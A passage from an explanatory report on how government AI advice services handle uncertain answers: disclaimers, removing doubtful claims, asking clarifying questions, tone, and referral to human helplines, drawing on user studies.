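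These measures generally made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own judgement, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, even though it pointed to particular words. A warning tied to one answer therefore isn't automatically better than a general one. Readers also have to understand the warning, and "I'm not sure" is easier to understand than a coloured word.

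None of these experiments compares a standing warning with the same warning attached only to doubtful answers. The case for specific warnings is based on separate studies with different tasks. A department could easily run the comparison on its own service.

A study of these warnings should measure what people do rather than ask them how much a warning affected them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate how much disclaimers influenced their opinion of short passages of advice. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to the ratings. But passages with no disclaimer were rated 3.12 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 for passages that had one, so the ratings are a poor measure of real influence. Some participants also took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more because of it.

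A warning may not protect the organisation either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. That case concerned a company and its customer, and warnings such as those on MyCity may do more to protect a public body, to the detriment of the person who relied on the answer.

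A service can also remove a doubtful claim instead of warning about it. Do and Geyer tested this on 148 fellow IBM employees, using AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. Highlighting the wrong facts left trust at about 3.2 out of 5, the same as for the original text. Removing them or making them vague raised trust to about 3.9. Participants then judged 86% to 90% of statements about the person correctly, compared with 66% when the wrong facts were highlighted and 78% with the original text.

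Trust rose here because the text had become more accurate, which justified the increase. But people had identified the false facts in advance, so the edited versions contained none. A real service would miss some of its errors, and readers might then trust those errors more because the rest of the answer looked accurate.

### Three replies to a question with a missing fact

Suppose the woman in Glasgow asks whether she can get the maternity grant but does not mention where she lives. The service could reply in at least three ways.

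| Reply | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | I am unable to answer that question. |
| Confident answer with a caveat below | Yes, you can get the grant if you receive Universal Credit. AI can make mistakes, so please check this information. |
| Question, then referral | Which part of the UK do you live in? (She replies that she lives in Scotland.) This grant does not cover Scotland, but you may be able to get a Pregnancy and Baby Payment. Social Security Scotland can tell you whether you qualify. |

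The flat refusal does not mislead her. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that if she then looked elsewhere, she would do better than if she had received a wrong answer. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that she would be very dissatisfied with the refusal. Nobody has measured how many people in her position would keep looking. Adding a reason and a link is sensible, but the evidence for giving a reason is about satisfaction, not whether people find the right answer.

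The confident answer has the least support. The person asking gets a false "yes" followed by a standing warning, and research on such warnings gives little reason to expect them to check the answer. GOV.UK Chat similarly answered "no" to a question about the winter fuel payment before giving the condition that could reverse that answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the response opened with an expression of doubt instead of a plain yes or no. Putting the condition first is therefore closer to what worked in that experiment, though no experiment has tested the effect of order alone.

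She can supply the deciding fact by answering the question in one more message. The best evidence on how people respond to such questions comes from Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Is That Clear?*, which also contains a warning. They gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it replied. Two-thirds of the replies broke one of the requirements the participant had been given.

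People who had answered questions were more satisfied and accepted more of the good replies unchanged, 76% compared with 61%. They also accepted more of the faulty ones, 52% compared with 39%, and spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81. They were more likely to miss a fault in the part of the task that a question had covered, accepting 60% of those replies compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

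Zheng and colleagues held the number of faults constant, but a good question should reduce it. If people accept 39% of wrong answers without a question and 52% after one, the question has to cut the error rate by more than a quarter for people to accept fewer wrong answers overall (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). Asking where the woman lives should easily do that, because her answer determines whether the grant is available. A question about a minor detail might not, and it could make her less careful about the rest of the reply.

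After the user answers its question, the service should check every condition again, including the ones it did not ask about. It should also state the fact it used, as in "because you live in Scotland", so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. Both recommendations are matters of judgement, as is combining a question with a referral, which none of these experiments tested.

The tone of the reply also matters. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed with incorrect information more often when it came from a warm chatbot than from a less warm one. A polite refusal does no harm, but friendliness should not make a doubtful answer more persuasive.

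### Referral to a person

The experiments end when the participant has read the reply, so advice on what should happen next is based on judgement and the record of existing helplines. If the reply gives only a telephone number, the person has to explain their question again, and may leave out the fact that made it difficult because they never knew it mattered.

With the person's permission, the service should pass on:

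- the question in the person's own words, and the language they prefer
- the facts they gave, and any that are still missing
- the guidance the service found, and its reason for declining
- anything it has already told them that might be wrong
- any deadline.

The person should see this summary and be able to correct it before the service sends it to an adviser. A model may have written it, and an adviser who trusts a mistaken summary will repeat the mistake, so the adviser should also confirm the facts that decide the case. If the service cannot transfer a conversation, as GOV.UK Chat could not at its launch, it can give the person the same summary to read out over the phone.

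A department also has to check that the helpline can take the calls. At GOV.UK Chat's answer rate of 88%, a service would decline 12,000 of every 100,000 questions within its scope. If half of those declines led to a phone call, the helpline would receive 6,000 calls. Some of the callers would have phoned anyway, so the department needs a trial to find out how many of the calls are additional.

When the helpline is full, the service should tell people before they call, give the expected wait and offer a callback. It should also show the deadline and the official page or form, so that people can act without getting through. Callers with a deadline that week should get help before those with months to spare. The service must not send people to a phone line that returns them to the chatbot.

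The service should also answer slightly more questions when the queue is long, because declining then does more harm. In the earlier example of a good adviser, the threshold for answering should fall from 0.85 as the wait grows. It should not fall below 0.7, the threshold for people who go without help, because a person can always give up on the call. Answers given at the lower threshold should begin by expressing doubt and link to the official page. If the queue is long every day, the department needs more advisers, because lowering the threshold means giving more wrong answers.
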